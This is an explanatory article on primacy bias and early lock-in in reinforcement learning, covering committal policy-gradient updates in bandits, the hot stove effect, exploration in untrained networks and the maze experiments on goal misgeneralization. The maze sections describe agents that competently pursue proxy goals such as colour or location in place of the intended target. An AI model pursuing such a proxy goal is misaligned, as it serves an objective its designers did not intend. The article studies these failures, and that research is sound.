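# Primacy bias and early lock-in in deep reinforcement learning

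## How a reinforcement learning agent makes its own training data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that bring it a numerical reward. Researchers have used it to play Go and Atari games, control robots and adjust the behaviour of large language models. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the agent's actions. Unlike most machine learning systems, the agent gathers its training data by acting, so what it happens to do early in training affects what it has the chance to learn later.

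Early lock-in is the possibility that such an accident becomes permanent. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) used the term "primacy bias" for a narrower problem, in which an agent overfits to early experience and learns worse afterwards. A network overfits when it matches the examples it has seen so closely that it does worse on others. Primacy bias concerns how well an agent performs, but lock-in might also affect which goal a well-performing agent pursues, which is why it interests AI safety researchers.

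### The maze agent

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) later rebuilt the experiment and described its details in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent receives the maze as a 64 by 64 pixel image and can move up, down, left or right. Its only reward is +10 for reaching the line. Each attempt ends when the agent reaches the line or after 500 steps. Mazes differ in layout, size, background and where the line is, so memorising a route does not help.

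Each attempt is an episode, and the sequence of situations and actions in it is a trajectory. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in situation s. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Before training, these weights are random and the agent wanders, but it still finds the line now and then. In the five-by-five mazes that Ramanauskas and Şimşek used for most of their runs, a randomly acting agent needed 96 steps on average to reach a target, and a trained one needed 4.

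The return is the total reward over an episode. Most algorithms discount it, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes:

R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here τ is the trajectory, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, the +10 reward for reaching the line is worth about 9.7 on the fourth move and about 3.8 on the ninety-sixth. Discounting therefore favours short routes.

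A value function gives the return an agent can expect from a given situation if it keeps following its current policy. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, an introductory text, writes it V^π(s), and writes Q^π(s,a) for the expected return when the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. The difference Q − V is the action's advantage, which measures how far its expected return exceeds the policy's average. Many algorithms raise the probability of actions with a positive estimated advantage and lower the probability of the rest. Both values depend on the policy π. A corridor that leads to the line has little value under a policy that usually turns back halfway, so an early estimate of the corridor's value partly reflects how poor the early policy was.

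Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best, in case they turn out better. Some agents explore by taking a random action with a small fixed probability. The maze agent explores because it draws each move from its policy's probabilities, so it gradually stops exploring in a situation as the probability of one move there approaches 1.

The random seed is a number that fixes a run's chance elements, such as the initial weights, the exploration noise and the order of the data. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiment, the seed set the initial weights and determined which mazes were used for training. Two runs that differ only in their seeds are the closest researchers can get to training the same agent twice, and any systematic difference between their results must come from chance.

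### Fixed data and self-made data

In supervised learning the designers supply the examples together with the right answers. A classifier that sorts pictures into lines and gems trains on a fixed collection D, and training looks for weights θ that make the average error on D small:

L(θ) = average of error(θ; x, y) over the examples (x, y) in D

The weights appear inside the error and nowhere else. If the classifier mistakes a line for a gem, the same picture comes round again on the next pass through the data, whatever the mistake was. The reinforcement learning objective looks similar, an average of the return R(τ) over trajectories, but the policy also determines how often each trajectory occurs:

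P(τ|π) = ρ₀(s₀) × the product over all steps of P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ|sₜ)

The first factor is the probability of the starting situation, and the terms P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) give the probability of where each move leads in the maze. Only the factor π(aₜ|sₜ) depends on the network's weights. Changing the weights therefore changes which trajectories become training data. For example, if the agent never enters a corridor, its training data contains no reward from the far end.

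Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, describe this as a circular dependency between data and model. They wanted to trace an agent's behaviour back to individual pieces of its experience, as other researchers do for networks trained on fixed datasets. This is harder for an agent because one record of experience changes the policy, the changed policy collects different records, and sampling is random, so no simple derivative links one record to the next. They therefore measured influence only within a single round of training. Such a method can't measure the long-run effect of an early accident, which is what matters for lock-in, so the evidence on it has to come mostly from experiments that rerun training with something changed.

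Continual learning lacks this feedback loop between the learner and its training data. The data also changes over time, but, as Nikishin and colleagues point out, the network has no influence over what data comes next.

Learning from its own data can also correct an agent's mistakes, as Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) describe in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If an agent overestimates an action, it takes that action, gets less than predicted and lowers the estimate, so the error is fairly easy to correct. If it underestimates an action, it tends to avoid it, and the error can last for as long as exploration is rare, because only exploration can bring in the data needed to correct it.

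### How long early experience stays in use

On-policy learning uses only data that the current policy produces. Off-policy learning can also use data from earlier versions of the policy or from other agents. Peng notes in *On-Policy vs Off-Policy Algorithms* that the data can also come from humans.

The maze agents learned on-policy, with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round, the agent plays a number of episodes with its current policy and trains on the records of those episodes, usually going over them several times. It then discards the records and starts the next round with new episodes from the updated policy. The first round's records can therefore affect later rounds only through the weights they produce and the behaviour that results from those weights.

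An off-policy agent usually stores past experience in a replay buffer and repeatedly samples training data from it. The replay ratio is the number of gradient updates (small adjustments of the weights) per environment step. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) uses it to measure how often an agent learns from existing data relative to acquiring new experience. In the paper's example, a buffer holds one million steps and its oldest contents come from a policy 250,000 updates old, so the agent makes one update for every four steps. According to *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025), top-performing agents now commonly make four or more updates per step, because the extra updates let them learn more from each interaction.

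Replay gives an agent more chances to train on early experience than on later experience. If the buffer keeps everything and each update draws B steps from it at random, an agent with a replay ratio of k will have drawn step i about kB × ln(T/i) times by step T. For k = 1, B = 256 and a million steps, that is roughly 1,770 draws for the thousandth step and 180 for the five-hundred-thousandth. Doubling the replay ratio doubles both numbers. Discarding the buffer's oldest contents limits the imbalance, as does sampling recent data more often.

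### Reward correlates and proxy goals

The line in the maze was yellow and diagonal, so a policy could reach it by heading for yellow things or for things of that shape. Its position was not fixed, so location did not help in finding it. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the target was a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, so a policy could succeed by going to the corner and ignoring the cheese. Colour, shape and location are examples of reward correlates, which are features or events that tend to accompany reward during training.

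When two correlates always occur together, the reward cannot separate them. For example, if a line is the only yellow object in every training maze, a reward for reaching the line and an imaginary reward for reaching a yellow object agree at every step. Every possible policy then earns the same expected return under both, and more training in the same mazes cannot change that. The difference shows only in a maze where the two features are separated, such as one with a red line and a yellow gem. Similarly, Brown and Young (2026) observe in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that when their maze agents had learned to reach one coloured shape and then faced pairs of unfamiliar objects, nothing in the training objective constrained which object they chose.

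A proxy goal is something correlated with reward that the trained agent competently pursues even where it no longer accompanies the intended goal. An agent that bumps into walls when its maze changes does not have a proxy goal in this sense, because it has lost an ability and shows no sign of pursuing a different goal. Langosco and colleagues call the competent kind of failure goal misgeneralization. They define it by behaviour, as acting capably while appearing to optimise a reward other than the intended one, so the term implies nothing about what goes on inside the network.

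When the reward does not determine which proxy an agent learns, Langosco and colleagues point to inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others. They expect agents to learn proxies that use simpler features or that provide feedback more often than the intended goal. If so, chance early in training may matter little, because the same bias would lead every run to the same proxy, and they report that behaviour in their experiments was consistent across seeds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who trained far more agents, found that a different seed could change the preference. These findings can both be true if bias makes one proxy likely and chance decides the remaining cases.

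Models can also learn proxies when their behaviour doesn't affect their training data. OpenAI's alignment blog cites a pneumonia classifier, trained on fixed data, that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of signs of the disease. Finding a proxy goal in a reinforcement learning agent is therefore no evidence that the agent's early behaviour caused it.

### Two loops and a way to tell them apart

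An early accident can have a lasting effect on an agent through its data or its network. In the data loop, the policy determines what data the agent collects, and those data then train the policy. An agent whose initial weights make it favor the right finds more of its first lines there, and its first updates may strengthen the habit. In the network loop, early training leaves the network less able to learn from later data, whatever those data contain. An agent in this condition could find the line in every episode and still not improve.

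In an ordinary training run, poor learning and poor data are hard to distinguish because each causes the other. A network that learns badly produces a poor policy, which collects poor data, and an observer sees only a performance curve that has stopped rising.

To test whether a stuck agent's data or its network is at fault, researchers can train a network with fresh random weights on the data the agent has collected. If the new network learns, the data were good enough and the problem was in the old network. Nikishin and colleagues did this with a simulated four-legged runner, and the fresh agent improved rapidly. Mila's *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a summary from the Montreal institute where they worked, also describes the converse intervention, in which the affected network is kept and continues to gather new experience.

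A fresh network's failure to learn from an old agent's data is much harder to interpret than a success, because the only cause may be that the network is learning from another agent's experience. Ostrovski and colleagues trained pairs of agents on Atari games. The active agent played, while the passive agent, which had its own initial weights, trained on the same data in the same order but did not choose any actions. The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately, even though the data were sufficient for the active one. The researchers attribute this mainly to actions that are rare in the data. The network misestimates the value of those actions, and the passive agent cannot correct the errors by trying them. Even when the passive agent began as an exact copy of a trained agent and learned from new data generated by the frozen original, it rapidly got worse in all but the easiest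 games.

Experimenters can reduce the handicap of learning passively by letting the fresh agent act. Nikishin and colleagues gave the new agent the old data as a starting buffer and let it add its own experience, but that new experience may account for part of its success. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) gives a passive agent the active agent's final buffer and a new seed, and the passive agent never adds to the data. This isolates the effect of the old data, but the agent is again handicapped by learning passively. To blame the data loop with any confidence, experimenters would want to see a fresh network fail on the stuck agent's data and succeed, under the same rules, on data from an agent that did well.

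Proxy goals have to be measured differently, because an agent that steers by colour and one that steers by shape both reach the line, and neither is stuck. One could train several fresh networks on a single agent's data and compare their choices with that agent's in new mazes. Agreement would mean little if nearly all agents share the same preference anyway. But if the original agent had an unusual preference and the fresh networks acquired it too, the preference probably came from the data. If they showed the common preference instead, the more likely cause would be the original agent's initial weights or some other chance factor in its training.

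*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses the term path dependence for the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. In reinforcement learning, the question is when a chance early tendency fades and when it fixes what the agent ends up doing or which goal it ends up pursuing. The maze suggests that the answer depends on the kind of tendency. A habit of turning right lowers the agent's return whenever the line is on the left, so training pushes against it, provided the agent still goes left often enough to find the line there. A preference for yellow over diagonal doesn't lower return in training, so the reward doesn't push against it. But while the two features are on the same object, this preference also hardly changes where the agent goes, so the data loop has little to amplify.

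## Why a policy can settle on the action it tried first

A habit that lowers an agent's return fades only if the agent keeps trying the alternative. Researchers study how this can fail in bandit problems, where the agent faces the same choice at every step and each option, called an arm, gives its reward immediately. The agent doesn't need to find a long sequence of actions, and there is no large network that early training could damage, so any lasting effect of early chance must come through the data loop. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond variance reduction* that an agent with only two arms can keep choosing the worse one forever, even when each arm's reward never varies.

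### The two-armed bandit

In their example the better arm always pays 1 and the worse arm always pays 0. The whole policy depends on a single number, θ, which sets the probability p of choosing the better arm:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0, the policy is equally likely to choose either arm, and the better arm becomes more likely as θ rises.

Policy-gradient algorithms learn by adjusting the probability of whatever the agent has just done. They usually compare the reward with a reference value, the baseline b. A reward above b makes the chosen action more likely, and a reward below b makes it less likely. Chung and colleagues used the natural policy gradient, a version that enlarges the update wherever the policy's probabilities would otherwise barely respond to a change in θ. With a step size of α, its updates are:

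- after the better arm: θ changes by α(1 − b)/p
- after the worse arm: θ changes by αb/(1 − p)

Because each update is divided by the probability of the draw, rare draws have large effects. The average change in θ is therefore the same for every baseline:

p × α(1 − b)/p + (1 − p) × αb/(1 − p) = α

On average, then, the update always raises θ, which makes the better arm more likely. But if the baseline b is negative, drawing the worse arm lowers θ, because its reward of 0 is above the baseline. The agent is then more likely to draw the worse arm again, which would lower θ further. Chung and colleagues use the term "committal behaviour" for the tendency of some updates to make any sampled action more likely, good or bad.

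Setting b to −1 has the same effect as giving the two arms rewards of 2 and 1 and using no baseline. The same problem can therefore arise in any task where every reward is positive and the algorithm doesn't subtract a baseline.

The following numbers are calculated from the paper's update rule and do not appear in the paper. Suppose that b = −1 and α = 1, and that the agent starts with even odds and keeps drawing the worse arm.

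| Draw | θ before the draw | Probability of the worse arm | Chance that every draw so far was the worse arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −2.00 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −3.14 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| 4 | −4.18 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 5 | −5.19 | 0.99 | 0.41 |

The probabilities in the third column approach 1 so quickly that their product levels off at about 0.41, so this agent has about a 41% chance of never trying the better arm. By the same method, its chance of never trying the worse arm is about 49%. The agent therefore keeps playing the first arm it drew forever in about nine out of ten runs.

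This can happen even though the average change always favours the better arm. Before the second draw, the agent has an 88% chance of drawing the worse arm again, which would lower θ by 1.1, and a 12% chance of drawing the better arm, which would raise θ by almost 17. The average change is +1, as the formula requires, but most agents move towards the worse arm. Each further draw of the worse arm makes the better arm less likely to be drawn, though drawing it would raise θ by more. Chung and colleagues proved that, for any fixed negative baseline and any fixed step size, there is a nonzero chance that the agent never draws the better arm.

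They also simulated the bandit with b = −1, running 100 agents for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that got stuck on the worse arm rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%. Larger steps also made the policy settle sooner. In the worked example, halving the step size reduces the chance of never trying the better arm from 41% to about 24%, and a step size of 0.1 reduces it to about 0.2%.

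### Why less noise is not enough

Researchers had mostly valued baselines because a good one reduces the variance of the updates, or how widely they scatter around their average. Reducing variance seems to be the right aim in the two-armed bandit. The baseline with the lowest variance is b = 1 − p, which makes both updates equal to +α, so the agent always moves toward the better arm. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 also works, because both updates then raise θ.

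Chung and colleagues added a third arm to show that a baseline with lower variance can lead to a worse policy. The arms pay 1, 0.7 and 0. If the agent starts by choosing among them evenly, the minimum-variance baseline is about 0.57. The second arm pays more than that, so drawing it makes it more likely to be drawn again. As the agent keeps drawing it, the baseline falls towards 0.5, the second arm still pays more than the baseline, and the agent may never draw the best arm. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 has a higher variance, but only the best arm pays more than it. Drawing either of the other arms then makes that arm less likely, and the agent reaches the optimal policy with probability 1. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing roughly what the two best arms pay.

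Another test compared two baselines with the same variance, one set half a point above the minimum-variance baseline and the other half a point below. The starting policy chose the best arm less than 1% of the time. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best arm, while some with the lower baseline settled on the second-best. The minimum-variance baseline also failed in some runs. It did very well in 40 runs where the starting policy chose each arm equally often, although the proof shows that it can fail there too. Failure was much more common when the starting policy was unfavourable.

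### How fast is too fast

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned committal behaviour into a quantity that can be calculated for a given algorithm. Imagine that the agent draws the same action a at every step. The committal rate measures how fast the algorithm then removes probability from all the other actions. Formally, it is the largest exponent κ (strictly, the upper limit of the exponents) for which

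t^κ × (1 − πₜ(a))

stays bounded as the number of steps t grows, where πₜ(a) is the probability of a after t steps. If the probability left for the other actions shrinks like 1/t, the committal rate is 1. If it shrinks like 1/t², the rate is 2, and if it shrinks exponentially, the rate is infinite.

They proved that an algorithm which learns from its own draws can be certain of reaching the best policy only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every inferior action. The reason lies in how the probabilities multiply. Suppose the probability left for the other actions at step t is 1/t. From the second step on, the chance of repeating the same action every time is

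1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …

which comes to 1/T after step T and eventually falls to zero, so the agent is bound to try something else. If the probability left is 1/t², the product is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …

and it never falls below 1/2. An agent that commits at this speed has an even chance of never trying anything else.

The natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite committal rate when all rewards are positive. The ordinary policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1. In the two-armed bandit, the ordinary gradient's updates are the natural gradient's updates given above multiplied by p(1 − p), so a draw of the worse arm changes θ by αbp. This change shrinks as the better arm becomes less likely, so the algorithm slows down as it approaches certainty.

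A low committal rate does not guarantee success, since an algorithm that never changes its policy has a rate of zero and learns nothing. Mei and colleagues also showed that an algorithm cannot both be certain of reaching the best policy and approach it faster than 1/t, unless it has outside information that lets it treat good and bad actions differently. Of the two methods, the natural gradient is much faster when it can use the exact average update, but it is also the one that can fail when it has to learn from individual draws.

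Mei and colleagues use this trade-off to explain why results in deep reinforcement learning vary so much with the random seed. Many popular algorithms, including the PPO that trained the maze agents, derive from the natural policy gradient, and on this account they cannot have its speed without some failed runs. Running several agents and keeping the best is therefore a sensible precaution. If each run has a 41% chance of failure, five independent runs would all fail only about 1% of the time. But the proofs assume rewards without noise, and they leave open how PPO's limit on the size of each policy change affects the results.

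### An unlucky first sample

Agents that choose actions by estimating the value of each one, instead of adjusting probabilities directly, can also get stuck, but for a different reason. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes the classic case. Two arms each give a reward of 0 or 1 with fixed probabilities, and a greedy learner, one that always picks the arm with the higher average so far, starts with one sample of each. Suppose the better arm gives 0 and the worse arm gives 1. The learner then picks the worse arm forever. The worse arm's average may fall, but it can never reach 0 because it includes that first success, and the better arm's average stays at 0 because the learner never tries it again. If the arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 80% and 50%, one learner in ten starts this way.

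Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this kind of bias the hot stove effect. Learners repeat what has gone well, so they are biased against any option that at first looks worse than it is. Ostrovski and colleagues described the same asymmetry between overestimates and underestimates in deep reinforcement learning. The greedy learner's problem begins with a misleading reward, but in Chung and colleagues' bandit, where rewards are never misleading, the agent can get stuck purely because of which arm it happened to draw.

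Taking more samples at the start gives only limited protection against lock-in. The chance that every early sample of the better arm gives a reward of 0 falls exponentially with the number of samples, but less extreme results can also cause lock-in. A greedy learner stays with the worse arm if the better arm's average starts below a level that the worse arm's average never falls to. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Bandit Social Learning* that a greedy learner has a substantial chance of failure even after many initial samples of each arm. Modest optimism about uncertain arms does not remove the problem. Greedy learning works in some settings, particularly where circumstances vary so much between choices that the learner tries every option anyway.

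The failure is permanent only if the learner abandons the option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, studied learners who sample a disappointing option less but don't abandon it. In his example, an option is worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. After the extra samples, a first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. The final estimate averages −0.14 across all learners, and 59% of learners end up with a negative estimate. This bias disappears as samples accumulate, so learners who keep sampling correct the error, though slowly.

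### What breaks the cycle, and what it costs

A higher baseline makes updates less committal. The usual baseline is the value function, which makes each update depend on the action's advantage. In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), Mei, Chung and others proved that this baseline lowers the committal rate of the natural policy gradient to 1 and guarantees that it reaches the best policy. If the agent draws one arm nearly all the time, its expected reward is nearly equal to that arm's reward, so the difference between the two, which drives the update, shrinks towards zero. When the agent eventually draws a better arm, its expected reward rises above the reward of the arm it had favoured, and that arm's probability begins to fall.

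An agent can take a very long time to leave a suboptimal action. In one simulation, the agent chose among 20 arms with very noisy rewards, which averaged about 0.97 for the best arm and 0.95 for the second best. The initial policy chose the second-best arm 88% of the time, and the agent took about eight million steps to leave it. The proof also assumes that the agent knows the true value of its policy, whereas a deep reinforcement learning agent has to estimate it with a network. If that network starts near zero in a task with positive rewards, its estimates will at first be too low, and the agent may behave for a while as if it had a committal baseline.

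If the baseline is higher than the best arm's reward, every action becomes less likely each time the agent takes it, and the policy never settles.

The agent can instead keep trying every action, whatever its policy currently favours. Chung and colleagues proved that this works in bandits with any bounded baseline, provided that the agent corrects for the difference between how often it samples an action and how often its policy would choose it. If εₜ is the smallest probability of any action at step t, the condition is that

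t × εₜ² → ∞

A fixed floor such as 5% satisfies this condition, and agents that take a random action with a small fixed probability have a fixed floor built in. A floor that shrinks like t^(−1/4) also satisfies it, but one that shrinks like t^(−1/2) or faster does not.

The floor reduces reward, because the agent must keep taking actions that it has good evidence against. It also protects single actions much better than sequences of them. Suppose an agent with four possible moves acts at random 10% of the time. Each move that its policy avoids then has a probability of 2.5%. If the only way to a better goal takes five such moves in a row, the agent will make them about once in a hundred million attempts. Mei and colleagues add that no fixed floor is possible when the number of actions is infinite, as it is for a robot that chooses how hard to push.

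An entropy bonus is a gentler way to keep options open. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices; it is zero when one action has probability 1 and highest when all are equally likely. Adding a multiple of the entropy to the objective discourages the policy from becoming certain, and it is a common remedy when language models lose variety in training. But, as Chung and colleagues note, it also prevents the policy from converging fully on the best action. With two arms whose rewards differ by Δ and a bonus of weight w, the objective is at its highest when the better arm has probability

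1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/w))

With an entropy bonus weighted at 0.2, the optimal policy chooses the better of two actions 99.3% of the time when their rewards differ by 1. When the difference is only 0.02, as it is between the two best arms in the 20-arm simulation, that falls to 52.5%, so the bonus nearly removes the preference for the better action.

Smaller policy updates give the agent more time to try different actions before the policy settles on one, but they also slow its escape from a bad policy. Denrell and March described the same dilemma in organisations, where slower or less precise learning makes people less likely to reject a good option on little evidence but more likely to persist with a bad one.

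Information from other sources can help a learner without slowing it down. *Hot Stove Effect*, Denrell's overview of research on people, points out that friends and employers expose us to activities we would otherwise have avoided. An off-policy agent can benefit in the same way from other agents' data, though Ostrovski and colleagues' passive learners show that this benefit is limited.

### From bandits to deep networks

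A bandit is a reinforcement learning problem with a single state. An algorithm that can fail in a bandit therefore cannot be guaranteed to succeed on every reinforcement learning problem, and this also holds for deep networks. The proofs do not establish how often such failures happen in a maze or an Atari game.

Chung and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in small grid worlds. In one, the agent started in a corner room of a four-room grid. The two neighbouring rooms contained goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the farthest room a goal worth 1. With the natural policy gradient and a baseline set 1 below the minimum-variance baseline, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. Higher baselines brought higher returns, though the policies did not fully converge. In a smaller grid, with a nearby goal worth 0.8 and a farther one worth 1, low baselines made the agent learn faster but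 sometimes settle for the nearer goal.

The pattern was weaker with the ordinary policy gradient. In the four-room grid, raising or lowering the baseline by the same amount made little difference. When the researchers scaled the change to the size of the updates, the higher baseline kept the policy more varied but reduced its returns. They say they do not fully understand why the two algorithms differ. These agents stored a separate set of numbers for every square of the grid, whereas a neural network uses the same weights in every situation. An update in one maze therefore also changes what the agent does in mazes it has not yet seen. This could spread an early habit before the agent has tested it elsewhere, but it could spread a correction just as easily.

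Deep reinforcement learning agents also learn from batches of experience rather than single draws. Mei and colleagues' results hold for any fixed batch size, but larger batches make some failures very unlikely. In a batch of 64 independent draws, an agent that chooses evenly between two arms will practically never miss either one. If it chooses one arm only 1% of the time, it has a 53% chance of missing that arm. For a deep network, the main danger is probably that it commits to something easy to find before it has come across something better, such as a distant goal that random wandering rarely reaches. It is less likely to commit to the first of two moves it makes equally often.

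Early commitment of this kind could plausibly explain why some training runs end with poor policies, but variation between seeds does not establish this, since damage to the network could produce the same variation. Early commitment also does not directly explain why two successful agents might pursue different proxy goals. All the bandits above have a better arm, and an agent that tries it often enough will learn to prefer it, whereas two reward correlates can yield exactly the same reward.

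## How a slight preference for one reward correlate grows

Suppose a maze contains a yellow gem and a red line, and reaching either one earns +10. If the agent can reach both equally well and the rewards stay equal, both choices have the same expected return, so neither has a positive advantage. The expected gradient (the average update over everything the agent might do) therefore favours neither. An agent that starts by choosing the gem 55% of the time should, on average, still do so at the end of training. Chance will move that percentage up or down, and committal updates can turn a chance run of one choice into a fixed habit, but a steady growth in the preference needs another cause.

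One possible cause is practice. An agent's expected return depends on how often it succeeds as well as on the reward for each success. An agent that goes for the gem more often gets more practice at reaching gems. Once it reaches gems more reliably than lines, going for the gem has the higher expected return, and gradient updates start to reinforce that choice.

The hot stove effect could also shift the agent's preference, because an agent that fails at the line a few times early on may give up on it too soon. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues, 2026) lists this effect among the possible sources of individual differences in animals and simulated agents.

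The network's features, the patterns its inner layers learn to detect, might also adapt to the target it pursues. A network that trains mostly on trips to the gem gets better at picking gems out of the image. But much of what the agent learns on those trips, such as how to follow a corridor, also helps it reach the line. The gem's advantage over the line is smaller when more of this skill carries over.

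### A model with two correlates

A small model shows how far practice alone can take a preference. It is an illustration, not a published result. Let p be the probability that the agent pursues correlate A, with 1 − p for B, and let qA and qB be its success rates when it pursues each. A success pays the same for both. The rates of change are:

- preference: p′ = a p(1 − p)(qA − qB)
- skill at A: qA′ = h p(1 − qA)
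- skill at B: qB′ = h(1 − p)(1 − qB)

The constant a sets how fast the preference responds to a difference in success, and h sets how fast practice improves a skill. The formula for p′ has the same form as the average natural-gradient update in Chung and colleagues' bandit, but uses the difference in success rates instead of the difference in rewards. The formulas for skill assume that each attempt removes part of the remaining failure rate and that practicing A does not affect skill at B, or vice versa.

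If p is exactly one half and the skills are equal, they stay equal and p never moves. But this balance is unstable. When both success rates equal q, the gap between them changes at the rate

qA′ − qB′ = h(2p − 1)(1 − q)

which is positive whenever p is above one half and q is below 1. The slightest lean towards A therefore opens a gap in A's favour, and the gap raises p. The gap cannot later change sign, because it would have to pass through zero, where the same formula would push it open again.

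Because of the factor 1 − q, the preference grows fastest while the agent is still bad at both tasks. Once the agent has mastered both, qA and qB are 1 and every rate of change is zero, whatever the value of p. Training can therefore end with any preference, and the agent's history determines which one.

The table follows the model in unit time steps, with a = 2, h = 0.2 and a starting preference of 0.55.

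| Step | p, if both skills start at 0.1 | qA in that run | qB in that run | p, if both skills start at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The unskilled agent comes to pursue A almost exclusively, and its success rate at B stops improving at about 0.60. The skilled agent's preference grows much more slowly and settles at about 0.70, by which time it can reach both targets reliably. A smaller initial preference mainly delays the outcome. An unskilled agent whose preference starts at 0.51 reaches 0.59 after ten steps and 0.87 after twenty.

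An agent that starts at 0.45 follows the mirror image of the first run, reaching 0.37 after five steps and 0.14 after ten. The two runs average 0.50 at every step, so a researcher who looked only at the average would see no preference. Govoni and colleagues make a related complaint that reports of average or best results in reinforcement learning research hide the range of behaviour that training can produce.

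The results depend on how quickly the preference responds compared with the rate of practice. If it responds slowly, the agent masters both skills before p has moved far. The model also leaves out random draws, which in a real agent would disturb even a perfectly balanced start. Its numbers can't be used to estimate how many training steps a real agent would need.

### The correlates must come apart in behaviour

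Practice can favour one correlate only if pursuing A leads the agent to act differently from pursuing B. In Langosco and colleagues' original maze, the yellow object was always the line, so pursuing either led to the same actions. The model's two success rates are then always equal, so qA − qB is zero and p does not change, however unskilled the agent is.

The preference for colour or shape then arises inside the network, and may depend on the initial weights, on which feature the layers detect first, or on how an update for one image changes the response to another. It can still reinforce itself, because a network that already predicts the reward well from colour has little error left from which to learn about shape. But this can also happen to a classifier trained on fixed data, so it doesn't require feedback between an agent's behaviour and its data. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's finding that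 the seed can change a preference between colour and shape is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the agents' own data amplified that preference.

At the other extreme, the correlates appear separately and only one of them is rewarded. If some training mazes contain a worthless yellow gem as well as the line, an agent that heads for yellow gets less reward, and training discourages the preference. The data loop can amplify a neutral preference only between these extremes, where the choice changes what the agent does but not how much reward it gets for succeeding. Examples are two rooms with equally good targets and two corridors that lead to the same line.

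Many training environments probably mix these cases. If colour and shape coincide in 95% of mazes, and the rest contain two separate targets that give equal reward, the feedback loop can operate only in that 5%. In the other 95%, every trip to the target gives the agent practice at reaching both the colour and the shape.

### Where the first lean comes from

An untrained network already tends to behave in particular ways, so a starting preference of exactly one half would be a coincidence. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (Adamczyk, 2025) studies these tendencies in a toy model in which the agent is a point moving through open space. A network with random weights receives the agent's position and outputs its next movement. Such networks usually give similar outputs for similar inputs, so each movement is nearly the same as the one before, and the agent's path is close to a straight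 line.

Adamczyk put a limit on how far the path can bend. Let s₀ be the starting position, sₜ the position after t steps and c the first movement. Then, under certain smoothness conditions on the environment,

|(sₜ − s₀) − ct| ≤ ½ δ Lₐ L_π t²

Here δ is the longest possible step, Lₐ measures how much a change in action affects the next position, and L_π measures how quickly the network's output changes with position. Suppose δ and Lₐ are both 1, L_π is 0.01, and the agent moves one unit per step. After ten steps, the agent is at most half a unit from where a straight line would have taken it. After a hundred steps, the limit is 50 units, so the path may have curved a great deal.

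An agent that follows a fixed random network and always starts from the same place will see much the same strip of space in every episode. Adamczyk notes that filling a replay buffer with this policy gives it little variety. A different seed would send the agent in a different direction and fill the buffer with other places. In another simulation, a barrier with a narrow gap divided the space, and agents with fixed random networks often missed the gap. Agents that drew new random weights at every step wandered more and would eventually get through, though slowly. Agents explored the far side more effectively when they kept one network for the first steps and then redrew it at every step.

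These simulated agents chose their actions without randomness. The maze agent's moves are partly random, which should weaken any tendency to go one way, but random moves do not guarantee broad exploration. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that each situation an agent reaches depends on the one before it, and that these correlations can prevent effective exploration, even though most methods assume that random actions produce it.

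Movement habits matter most for reward correlates that involve location. A policy that drifts right will reach targets on the right more often, which gives the agent both a slight preference for the right and some early practice at reaching targets there. Movement habits cannot favour colour over shape when both belong to the same object. Adamczyk's simulations did not include a reward, so they do not show that the initial bias survives training.

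### Learning traps in people

Psychologists have run experiments in which the learner's choices determine the feedback and more than one imperfect rule works equally well. Rich and Gureckis (*The limits of learning*, 2018) call a false belief that survives extensive experience a "learning trap". Li, Gureckis and Hayes (*Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, 2021) describe and repeat the task.

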